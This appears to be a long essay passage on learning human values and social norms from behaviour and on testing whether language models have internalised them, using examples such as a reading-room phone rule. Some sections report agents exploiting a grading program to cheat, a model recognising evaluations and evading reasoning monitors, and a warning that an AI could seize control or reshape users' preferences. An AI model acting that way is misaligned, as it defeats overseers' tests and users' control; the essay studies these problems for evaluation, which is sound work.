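*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, for instance by relying on habits to save the effort of planning. A learner would then give more weight to decisions that people make after long thought. The guest praised the vase within a second, so that praise should count for less than a note that took all evening to write.

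Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this may avoid the problem in the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely hard to put into practice. Recordings can supply some of the evidence, such as hesitations, if the transcriber keeps them. But recordings seldom show a person returning to a decision after a week's thought.

Recorded talk can supply many of people's own explanations and regrets. On the way home, the guest might say "I should have told her we have no room for it", which would support the pressure explanation, or "Did you see how pleased she was?", which would support kindness. Silent behaviour, such as a driver's choice of route, includes no such comments.

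Expressing regret is also behaviour, however, and the guest may do it only because a companion hated the vase. Treating the regret as sincere is a normative assumption, though a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The same regret expressed to several listeners would be better evidence than one remark in the car.

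Observing the same person with different people can help in a similar way. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, found they could separate what agents want for themselves from how much they care about others by placing the agents in different groups. The separation depends on their model's assumption that agents weigh their own welfare against that of others. Recordings of the guest with a boss, a sister and a stranger would offer comparable evidence, but most collections contain only one conversation per person or pair.

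An assistant can also ask the guest, "Do you want reassurance, or should I point out everything I'd change?" This isn't possible with a recording, although it may show how the guest answered someone else's question. The guest's reply to the assistant wouldn't prove what the guest values either, but it would be much more relevant to the toast than a remark about a vase.

Treating too much behaviour as error is also risky. An assistant that concludes the guest is an honest person who keeps giving in to pressure might tell the host the truth on the guest's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine that serves an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from that person. It could also gain by changing the person's apparent preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

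### Role norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are the right target. A preference ranks two options but leaves out the reasons. In their account, people evaluate the options by separate values, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. Sometimes they can't finish the weighing, for example when choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom. A single reward number can't represent this, because it makes every pair of options comparable.

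They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. For a general assistant, they propose using the standards of its social role instead, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on.

This removes much of the difficulty about the guest. A good adviser asked for frank advice gives it tactfully, whatever the guest's reasons for praising the vase. The assistant therefore doesn't need to work out whether the guest was being kind, responding to pressure or following a script. It still has to infer some of the guest's aims, such as whether the guest wants the toast to be funny, because it can't be helpful without knowing what the guest is trying to do.

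Recorded talk contains complaints about friends who flattered and doctors who were too blunt, from which a language model can learn roughly what people mean by "tactful" or "two-faced". Such talk can inform role norms, but it can't supply the agreement on them, because the speakers never discussed what an AI assistant owes the people it advises. The proposal also moves part of the problem into the negotiation, since the people negotiating a role may disagree about values or leave out somebody the role affects.

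### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Researchers have tried inferring values from behaviour, though so far mostly in games and simulations. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 300 US adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player worked in one half of a kitchen and earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. The left player had onions close to the stove, while the right player had to walk much further. The left player could leave an onion on a shared counter for the other, but this took time and therefore lost points. A program played the other cook and called for help, but the participants didn't know it was a program.

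In the opening round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues expected a difference because earlier research described Latinos in the US as more collectivist. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each group valued features of the game, such as an onion in one's own pot or in the other cook's hands. The program that learned from Latino players assigned more value to the other cook having an onion than the program that learned from White players did, and it also favoured sharing over cooking more strongly in six new kitchen layouts.

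The researchers next gave the programs a different problem, in which each program repeatedly chose whether to keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer partner. The program that had learned from Latino players donated more often. This goes beyond copying, but the researchers made the crucial connection by hand when they treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource". No people played the donation game, so it is unknown whether the two groups would differ there as the programs did.

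A group's average also poorly predicts how much any one person shares. An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), reports an effect size of 0.40 for the group difference. If sharing followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained 8% of the variation in sharing.

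The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. Participants who had received onions from the program in the middle round shared more in the last one, while those who had received none hardly changed. A minute of help therefore changed the behaviour that a learner would use to infer their values.

Sharing an onion, like praising a vase, can have several motives. A player might be generous, might give in to the repeated calls for help, or might not care about points that earned no money. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a cash reward for soups could have changed the result, and they didn't measure what players believed or intended. Their study shows that a program can learn a group's average tendency and apply it to related tasks, but we can still only assume that this tendency reflects a value.

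### Recovering the weights of several values

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried to work out how an agent ranks several values at once. Their method first learns what each value means in a particular setting from comparisons of how well two courses of action serve it. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much weight each agent gives each value.

In their example, a driver can take a quick, congested route through a city or a slower, more economical motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2(−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2(−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. This driver takes the motorway despite caring more about efficiency, so an observer who saw only this trip could easily conclude that the driver cares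 more about sustainability.

The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters balanced professional caution against saving as many lives as possible. The method recovered the weight they gave each value almost exactly and predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

The other simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai and added comfort to the two values in the example. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The method estimated these weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447 respectively. Although it wrongly gave sustainability some weight, the routes it chose matched the driver's perfectly, and it predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes.

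The error arose because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights fit the same trips. It would do little harm until something, such as a change in the cars, separated the two values. Conversation probably has the same problem, because a polite remark often serves both kindness and the speaker's wish to be liked.

These simulations avoid the hardest part of the theorem. The simulated agents did choose by fixed weights, apart from randomness of a known kind in the firefighters, and the method was given their complete decision rules rather than a sample of their actions. The researchers also chose the list of values in advance and assumed that everyone understood each value the same way. People in a recorded argument about fairness may disagree about what fairness is, and no set of weights would represent that disagreement.

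### From what people value to what they should value

Even a perfect account of a group's values would only describe the group. The philosopher David Hume argued that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as a case of this. A system that learns from people therefore needs to distinguish what a community thinks people should do from what the system itself should do.

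Many disagreements between communities cause no difficulty. The assistant can write "David" in one office and "Director Miller" in another without deciding which office is right. In other cases, a wider institution sets limits on local norms. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell give the example of religious groups in the US, which are allowed to shun members for immodest dress but not to physically abuse children.

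Norms that are both widespread and harmful are harder to handle. Suppose the staff of an office imitate a colleague's accent as a joke and exclude anyone who objects. A system that is good at inferring norms from sanctions would learn this one quickly. Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system learning from a group could acquire its stereotypes and discrimination. Inferring the group's values might not help, because the staff could sincerely value the closeness they get from the joke.

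### Fixed moral axioms

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, proposes giving learning systems a small set of very general moral axioms that training data can't overturn, such as the worth of human beings and the wrongness of harming them. Olson argues that a system that learns all its norms from data will hold good ones only by luck, because it would have learned the opposite just as easily from bad data.

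The system would try to trace each learned norm back to an axiom. "Don't hit your brother with a bat" follows from the axiom that harm is wrong, whereas "Wear a suit to the meeting" rests only on what people expect. If new data contradicted both norms, the system should revise the one about suits and keep the one about hitting. If the staff of an office approved of mocking a colleague, the system would record their approval but still decline to join in.

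Olson raises the objection that whoever writes the axioms is one more person telling the system what to do, so the system would merely trust its programmers more than other people. Olson compares this to the view that an act is right because God commands it, and replies that very abstract axioms depend less on any one society's outlook.

The reply creates another problem, because more abstract axioms settle fewer cases. The office staff could agree that harm is wrong and still insist that the joke is harmless. Olson accepts that a system would need a great deal of experience of the world to know what counts as harm, but much of that experience would come from the same people whose norms the axioms were supposed to check. The boundary between morality and convention is also disputable. Olson's example of a merely conventional breach is a boy entering a girls' bathroom, which many people discuss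 in moral terms.

### Norms that communities keep revising

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell have the opposite concern, that any values a developer fixes in advance will go out of date. They propose new bodies called Model Specification Institutions to help AI agents keep up as communities revise their norms. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would maintain a document of standards, produce training examples, and answer agents' questions as they arise. Democratic procedures, not AI companies, would determine who takes part.

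For example, a retailers' association might set up such a body and adopt a standard against giving in to political pressure. The purchasing agent could then infer that it shouldn't drop a supplier for opposing an official's re-election. If the official instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent could refer the question to a jury, or to a program that predicts the jury's verdict. This approach handles gaps and new situations much better than a fixed list of axioms would.

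Its weakness is that a community can enforce a terrible norm very reliably. The underlying theory explains why people keep to a shared set of rules. In that theory, features such as clarity and neutrality matter because they make the order stable, but a stable order can still have bad rules. The authors mention that businesses once had no obligation to serve customers of all races and now do. An agent that followed the earlier norm would have helped to maintain it. The authors also want agents to penalise people who break a community's norms, so the agent might even have refused to deal with a shop that served everyone.

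They answer this in part by defining a democratic order as one that reflects the equal worth and dignity of all and lets its members reshape its institutions. They also want people to be able to tell whether an agent is deliberately contesting a norm or has gone wrong. But people whom the majority excludes have no protection unless equal worth can overrule what the majority enforces, and if it can, it functions as one of Olson's axioms.

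The two proposals could work together, with a few fixed limits on harm and communities deciding almost everything else. Someone would still have to judge what the limits mean in a particular office, and the colleague with the accent is best placed to do so. A recording may not show what that colleague thinks, since targets of a joke often laugh along. An assistant that suspected this would do better to ask the colleague in private than to go by how many others laughed.

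## Testing whether a system understands and has internalised what it learned

An assistant might ask the mocked colleague in private because it has worked out that the joke could hurt, or because its training text includes many advice columns that recommend discussing awkward work matters privately. The colleague would get the same message either way. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the first explanation could ever be true of a language model, and experiments can settle only part of that disagreement.

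### Can words alone teach what a norm means?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that Chinese speakers think a native speaker wrote the answers, yet the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer is in the same position, since it too handles symbols only by their form. Critics replied that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing.

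The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and then starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks. In their view, meaning is the link between words and what speakers intend to do with them, and text contains only the words.

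Bender and Koller's argument implies that a language model could write "Sorry, I'll go outside" without any understanding of what the apology is for, because a ringtone has never interrupted its reading. Their argument is about systems that learn from form alone, so training on sound and video would weaken it.

Browning and LeCun, in *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*, argue instead from what speakers have at stake. Writing when Microsoft and Google were first adding chatbots to their search engines, they distinguish conforming to norms from being bound by them. People who say the wrong thing can lose a job or a second date, and their upbringing trains them to feel shame and anger at the right moments. A chatbot has no reputation to defend and wants nothing from the conversation, so it follows the usual script only while that is the most likely continuation. Browning and LeCun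 wrote that a slightly different prompt could set off a racist tirade, and that a chatbot might apologise for a correct answer if a user called it wrong.

Reputation explains less about internalising norms than Browning and LeCun's essay implies. They remark that even "self-interested jerks" behave well to avoid being shamed, but someone with only that motive hasn't internalised the norm. The conscience they also describe is much closer to internalisation.

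### People as pattern completers

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, question the human side of this contrast. They model a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain, who decides what to do by completing the pattern a situation has begun. In effect, the actor works out what someone like them usually does in such a situation, and does that.

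In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. What she sees and the memories it brings up enter a temporary workspace z, and her action is a likely continuation of z, drawn from p(a | z). If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, she probably eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would affect her more strongly and in many more situations. She doesn't need a memory to stop her from eating a plate, because the weights behind p already make that very unlikely.

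People can put an explicit norm into words, but it works only when they recall it and attend to it. An implicit norm, such as how far apart to stand while talking, has entered the weights through repetition, and people follow it without being able to state it precisely. A sanction is social information that reverses which of two actions is more likely. For example, a phone's owner may be more likely to answer at the desk than to go outside, until a stranger asks them to take the call outside. The same reversal can happen for every reader who overhears the request, and the theory explains it without any built-in reward or punishment.

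Leibo (2025) argues in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that people often enforce norms they cannot justify, and that they find it hard to tell which parts of their morality are arbitrary customs, such as not wearing hot pink to a funeral, and which have some deeper reason. If this is right, saying that a language model "only completes patterns" doesn't distinguish it from a person.

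The theory is hard to refute, however, because it can accommodate any way of deciding. Leibo and colleagues say that pattern completion can reproduce everything that reward-based theories explain, including the careful weighing of consequences, which they treat as one more learned procedure. Some of their evidence comes from studies in which language models predict activity in the brain's language areas. That suggests people and models process sentences in similar ways, but it doesn't show that they choose how to act in similar ways. The theory also starts with adults who already have a culture and, as Leibo and colleagues accept, explains less about how a child acquires one.

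### What the two sides predict

Bender and Koller's argument predicts failures when a good reply depends on something that nobody has described in words. Their own example no longer shows this, since current models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender of the argument could reply that a model's training text often mentions bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only the islanders' messages. A fairer test would use an unusual physical situation. For example, a phone set to vibrate makes little noise in a pocket but a lot on a hollow wooden desk. A system that connects the library's rule with noise should treat the two cases differently.

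Browning and LeCun predicted that models would stop behaving well when the prompt changed. Assistants are now much harder to provoke into tirades than when their essay was written, which counts against the strong form of that claim. Testers can still easily check whether a model apologises for a correct answer.

Leibo and colleagues predict that implicit norms will usually override explicit ones when the two conflict. They also predict that implicit norms will change through repetition and hardly at all through argument, and will survive distraction better than explicit ones. They compare this with AI systems, where changing the weights produces a behaviour more reliably than asking for it in a prompt. The simulated group chats fit this pattern, since models often kept using first names when everyone else used titles.

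These predictions pose a problem for the definition of internalising, which requires a norm to respond to reasons. If norms in the weights don't respond to arguments, a system with a deeply trained rule about phones would follow it reliably on ordinary days but be poor at making an exception for the hospital. A system, like a person, would need both the trained habit and some ability to reason about the case at hand.

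No behavioural test can settle Searle's case, because he stipulates that the answers are perfect. Such tests also can't settle whether a model "really" cares, if caring would change nothing it does. This limit matters little to a librarian deciding whether to allow an assistant that manages readers' phones, but a lot to someone asking whether the assistant deserves blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two issues. It concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Researchers can at least try to measure competence in a weaker sense, as the capacity to identify what is morally relevant and judge accordingly.

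### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, set out how to measure moral competence in *Nature* in February 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes their proposals with help from co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. Moral competence means producing morally appropriate outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations, whereas moral performance requires only that the outputs be appropriate. For example, an assistant shows competence if it silences a phone because people are reading, but only performance if it does so because the word "library" often appears near the word "quiet".

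The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling real moral reasoning from an imitation of it by looking at outputs. It is especially serious for language models because their training data includes most of the standard test questions and discussion of the answers. Reading a model's justification closely doesn't help much. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, people guessed whether a human or a language model had written a justification, and they were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Typos and length influenced their guesses. They also agreed less with judgements they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them, so using a panel of human markers introduces a bias.

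Haas and colleagues propose tests that make imitation harder. Some use questions that no model is likely to have seen. One involves an artificial insemination that makes a father his own half-brother, presumably because a model relying on familiar patterns would mistake the case for incest. Others repeat a question in different words and formats, since researchers have found that models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple-choice or open-ended. A third kind changes details that should or should not affect the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is more acceptable when the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week should make no difference.

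The results of the swaps can be summarised by the score r − i, where r is the share of relevant changes that alter the model's verdict as they should, and i is the share of irrelevant changes that alter it. The score is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always answers "take the call outside" or changes its verdict at random. For the reading room, relevant changes would include emptying the room of readers or making the caller a hospital, while irrelevant ones would include changing the day of the week or the colour of the phone.

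*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also looks for stability, because a model may imitate moral reasoning without having lasting commitments. It proposes measuring the structure of a model's judgements before deciding which values the model should have. This avoids arguments about whose answers are correct, but a model with thoroughly bad values could also be very consistent.

Differences between cultures complicate all these tests. UAB Reporter reports a suggestion to develop culturally specific evaluations, because moral standards vary around the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes variation within the models themselves, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding any of them. An assistant that serves two offices with opposite rules about first names needs to be able to follow both. It fails only if the phrasing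 of a request, rather than the office, determines which rule it follows.

Questions with an agreed answer, such as whether to be quiet in a library, can also make a model seem to understand more than it does. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgements well where people mostly agreed, but relied on a narrower set of values than people did where they disagreed.

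### What most evaluations leave out

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Nearly all test what verdict the model gives, and far fewer examine how it reaches that verdict.

| What the evaluation does | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asks for a moral verdict | 68 |
| Compares verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
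| Asks the model to justify its verdict | 33 |
| Checks consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Tests how the model weighs morally relevant features | 23 |
| Tests whether a prompt can guide the model to another moral outlook | 13 |
| Tests whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |
| Lets the model act in a changing situation | 2 |
| Gives the model raw information to search for what matters | 1 |

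The last row shows the most serious gap. The question "Ana's phone rings in a silent reading room where people are studying. Should she answer it?" contains all the relevant facts and almost no others. An assistant in use might get only the calendar entry "2pm, RR2, return Hobbes", among forty others. It would first have to notice that the entry has anything to do with noise.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this matters. They gave six language models twelve short moral cases from published datasets and asked which features were morally relevant, how important each was, and what else they would want to know. Online participants answered the same questions. Then 590 other people chose the better answer in each pair they were shown. For a second experiment, the researchers used twelve new cases, removing morally loaded words and including irrelevant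 details. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

Each score β is the log-odds that judges prefer the model's answer to a human one, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−β)). On picking out the relevant features of the published cases, GPT-4o scored 0.33 (about 58%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 (53%). No model did significantly worse than people on any task in the published cases. In the new cases, Claude fell to −0.35 (41%), and Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people. The other three models, including GPT-4o, did not differ reliably from people.

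This is a real but modest reversal for Claude. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers chose the best of several for each case. The second experiment changed the familiarity of the cases, their wording and the amount of irrelevant detail at once, so it can't show that the detail caused the drop. Most of its judges lived in Britain, whereas most of those in the first experiment lived in North America. The philosophers did no better than the other participants, which may mean that the judges couldn't recognise good moral analysis.

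All six models are also old now. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that the existing data support a much more optimistic view. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that anyone who brings a moral problem to a leading model will almost certainly get a more sensible answer than most people would give. That may well be true, but the person who brings the problem has already noticed that it is a moral one. The essay's other example, that models decide which of an enormous number of ordinary requests to refuse, is stronger because nobody marks those requests as moral problems beforehand.

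A model that grades another model's moral perception needs the same ability that the test is meant to measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids the need for a grader by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter morally. Researchers can run this check on thousands of cases, but a model that consistently overlooked a moral feature would still pass.

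### Four tests for the reading-room rule

Suppose a developer has trained a model on recordings from one library and wants to know whether it has internalised the rule about phones. The developer could test for each of the four marks of internalising.

| Mark | Situation | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the norm to new situations | A voice message played aloud, a phone buzzing on a hollow desk, and a call in the café, none of them in the recordings | Treats the first two as breaches and the third as fine | Objects only to spoken calls, or to noise anywhere |
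| Separates the norm from habits | Almost every recorded reader wears headphones. One newcomer has none, and another takes a call | Objects only to the call | Tells the first newcomer to put on headphones |
| Acts as it says | The assistant is sorting a user's messages, and the calendar shows that the user is in the reading room | Silences the ringer unasked | States the rule perfectly when asked but leaves the ringer on |
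| Responds to reasons and change | A hospital rings with urgent news. Later, the library turns the room into a space for group work | Alerts the user to the hospital's call, and drops the rule after the change | Blocks the hospital's call, or goes on enforcing the old rule |

Testing the model on new situations requires comparing it with a copy that was not trained on the recordings. If the copy also passes, the recordings may have taught the model nothing. The copy will probably pass if the library of recordings is ordinary, since models already predict ratings of everyday behaviour better than almost any individual. The developer should therefore add a rule that nobody could guess, such as a ban on cups on the windowsill, and check whether only the trained model extends it to a vase or a bottle.

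The test of habits is fair only if the recordings include a few readers without headphones whom nobody rebukes. The test should also record separately what the model does and what it objects to. Results from one model may not carry over to another. The small models in the debates copied habits freely, but GPT-5.6 Sol mostly ignored them in the simulated café.

To test whether conduct matches the stated rule, the developer should ask about the rule in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't serve as a reminder. Following the rule should also take more effort than breaking it. For example, if the user is waiting for a parcel and has asked to be reachable, a loud ringer is the easiest way to satisfy the request, but following the rule means finding a quieter way. The test should include many messages, most of them dull. If Leibo and colleagues are right about distraction, the assistant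 should then follow a rule in its weights more reliably than a rule in its prompt.

The last test should pair a good reason with mere pressure, since the two can look alike. In one version, a notice from the library announces that calls are now allowed, and in the other, a caller insists that "everyone takes calls in here now" but offers no evidence. Only a model that weighs the reason would handle both correctly, because one that gives way to anyone would fail with the caller and a completely rigid one would fail with the notice.

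The developer should report the four results separately, because a model that passed every test except the one about conduct would have a high average score but still fail to follow norms in practice, such as silencing phones in libraries.

### How many trials are enough

A model that never breaks a rule during a test may still break it occasionally. If it breaks the rule with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no breaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that leaves the ringer on in 1% of cases would therefore get through 300 trials without a breach about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score over 300 trials is still consistent with a true breach rate of about 1%.

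If a system commits no breaches in n trials, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that breaches happen less than once in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a breach. Whether that much testing is needed depends on the use. If an assistant handled a million ringing phones a day, a 1% failure rate would disturb 10,000 rooms a day.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is rarely true in tests of language models. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenes, each in ten slightly different wordings, and the model always treats the ten versions alike. The developer then has only 30 independent results, and a record with no failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. New scenes add much more information than new wordings, although new wordings are still useful for finding brittleness.

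Trials can also influence each other. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports on an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 AI agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded the answers, the trick spread in 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents ended up cheating. If each agent had decided alone, this result would suggest a true cheating rate of roughly 8% to 22%. Because the trick spread between agents, the experiment is closer to a single trial of a community, and a second run might produce no cheating or far more.

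### What models say and what they do

The cheating agents also illustrate the gap between a stated rule and conduct. The instruction was explicit, and the agents could probably have repeated it. About a quarter of them reported the cheating, so the rule did guide some behaviour, including the kind of enforcement that sustains norms among people. A questionnaire about cheating would probably have missed both the breaches and the reports.

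Snoswell and colleagues conclude that language models understand morality far better than they practise it, and that a model's grasp of a moral concept doesn't predict whether it will act on it. They see this gap as an opportunity, because a model that judges conduct well could help to train one that behaves well. The same gap appears in the finding that models often endorsed benevolence, though their replies matched that endorsement hardly better than chance. These results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in everyday manners, where breaking the rule seldom helps a model to finish its task.

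Long conversations can widen the gap, because a value that is prominent in the first reply may fade later. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had three open models talk for ten turns with another model that played the user. The conversations involved conflicts between two legitimate values, such as universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power (getting ahead oneself). The researchers steered the assistant towards one value and had the user push for the same value or the opposite one. They compared four steering methods across ten scenarios.

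Without any steering, all three models leaned towards universalism over power and personal freedom over security. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistants tended to follow. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the model usually followed whichever matched its original leaning. Many effects that looked successful at first had faded or reversed by the end.

The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, shows this clearly. Liscio and colleagues measured the balance between the two values from the model's internal activity, in standard deviations, and calculated drift as the balance in the last turn minus the balance in the first. Without steering, the model hardly drifted (−0.01). When the system prompt favoured power and the user favoured universalism, it drifted 1.53 towards universalism. Even when both favoured power, it drifted 0.94 the other way.

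This is roughly what Leibo and colleagues' theory predicts, since the tendency in the weights outlasted the instruction in the prompt. That persistence is reassuring when the trained tendency is good and a user is trying to wear it down, but it is a problem for a library or office that states its local norms in a prompt and expects them to last. The reading-room test should therefore present the assistant with a ringing phone early in the conversation and again much later.

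### When a model recognises the test

The third mark requires a system to follow a norm when nobody is watching. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its good conduct in the test shows only how it behaves when it has reason to think someone is watching. Testing people presents the same difficulty, since how someone drives in front of an examiner tells us little about how they drive alone.

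Current models can detect that they are being tested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, describes more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make good test results harder to interpret, though neither shows that the model behaves worse in ordinary use.

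Some invented numbers show how much harder this becomes. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never breaks the phone rule in those. It breaks the rule 5% of the time in the tests it doesn't recognise and in all ordinary use. Its breach rate in testing is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. It would also have a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a breach. More trials would only make the estimate of the 0.5% rate more precise.

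More realistic tests help. A developer could build them from real calendars and messages, with their owners' permission, and place the ringing phone in the middle of a long, tedious task. Sampling the assistant's conduct in actual use would be better still, though it raises the same consent problems as recording people's conversations. The developer could also compare cases where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with cases where it doesn't. That comparison is only as reliable as the written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

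### Evidence from inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal things that its replies do not. Liscio and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula that computes scores from this activity. The probe calculates s = Wh + b, where h is the list of numbers at one layer after the model has processed a conversation, and s is a list of ten scores, one for each value in a well-known psychological theory. They fitted W and b on texts already labelled with values, and the probes reached an AUC of 82% to 84%. That is accurate enough to follow trends over many conversations but not to judge a single reply.

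A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it. For example, conversations about getting ahead at work might raise the score for power whatever the assistant recommends. To find out what drives the behaviour, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and observe the effect. Two of Liscio and colleagues' steering methods do this by adding a vector to h that points from one value towards its opposite. Their effects reversed less often than those of prompts, but steering in one direction made the conversations incoherent.

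The reading-room rule allows a test that comes about as close as an experiment can to distinguishing moral competence from a facsimile. A developer could train one probe to detect that people nearby are trying to concentrate and another to detect a library setting, then remove each signal in turn while the assistant was managing the user's phone. If the assistant stopped silencing the ringer only when the library signal was missing, it had probably learned to associate libraries with silence. If it stopped when the signal about other people was missing, its behaviour depended on the reason for the rule.

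The same method could help with models that recognise tests. A developer could look for internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, suppress it, and check whether the assistant still silenced the phone. A large change in behaviour would suggest that the assistant's good conduct depended on recognising the test.

None of this would persuade Searle, whose rulebook could contain any number of intermediate steps. Removing any signal may also damage a model's general abilities, and a damaged assistant might leave the ringer on because it misread the calendar. The developer should therefore also make a random change of the same size, and check that the assistant still reads the calendar correctly and silences the phone.
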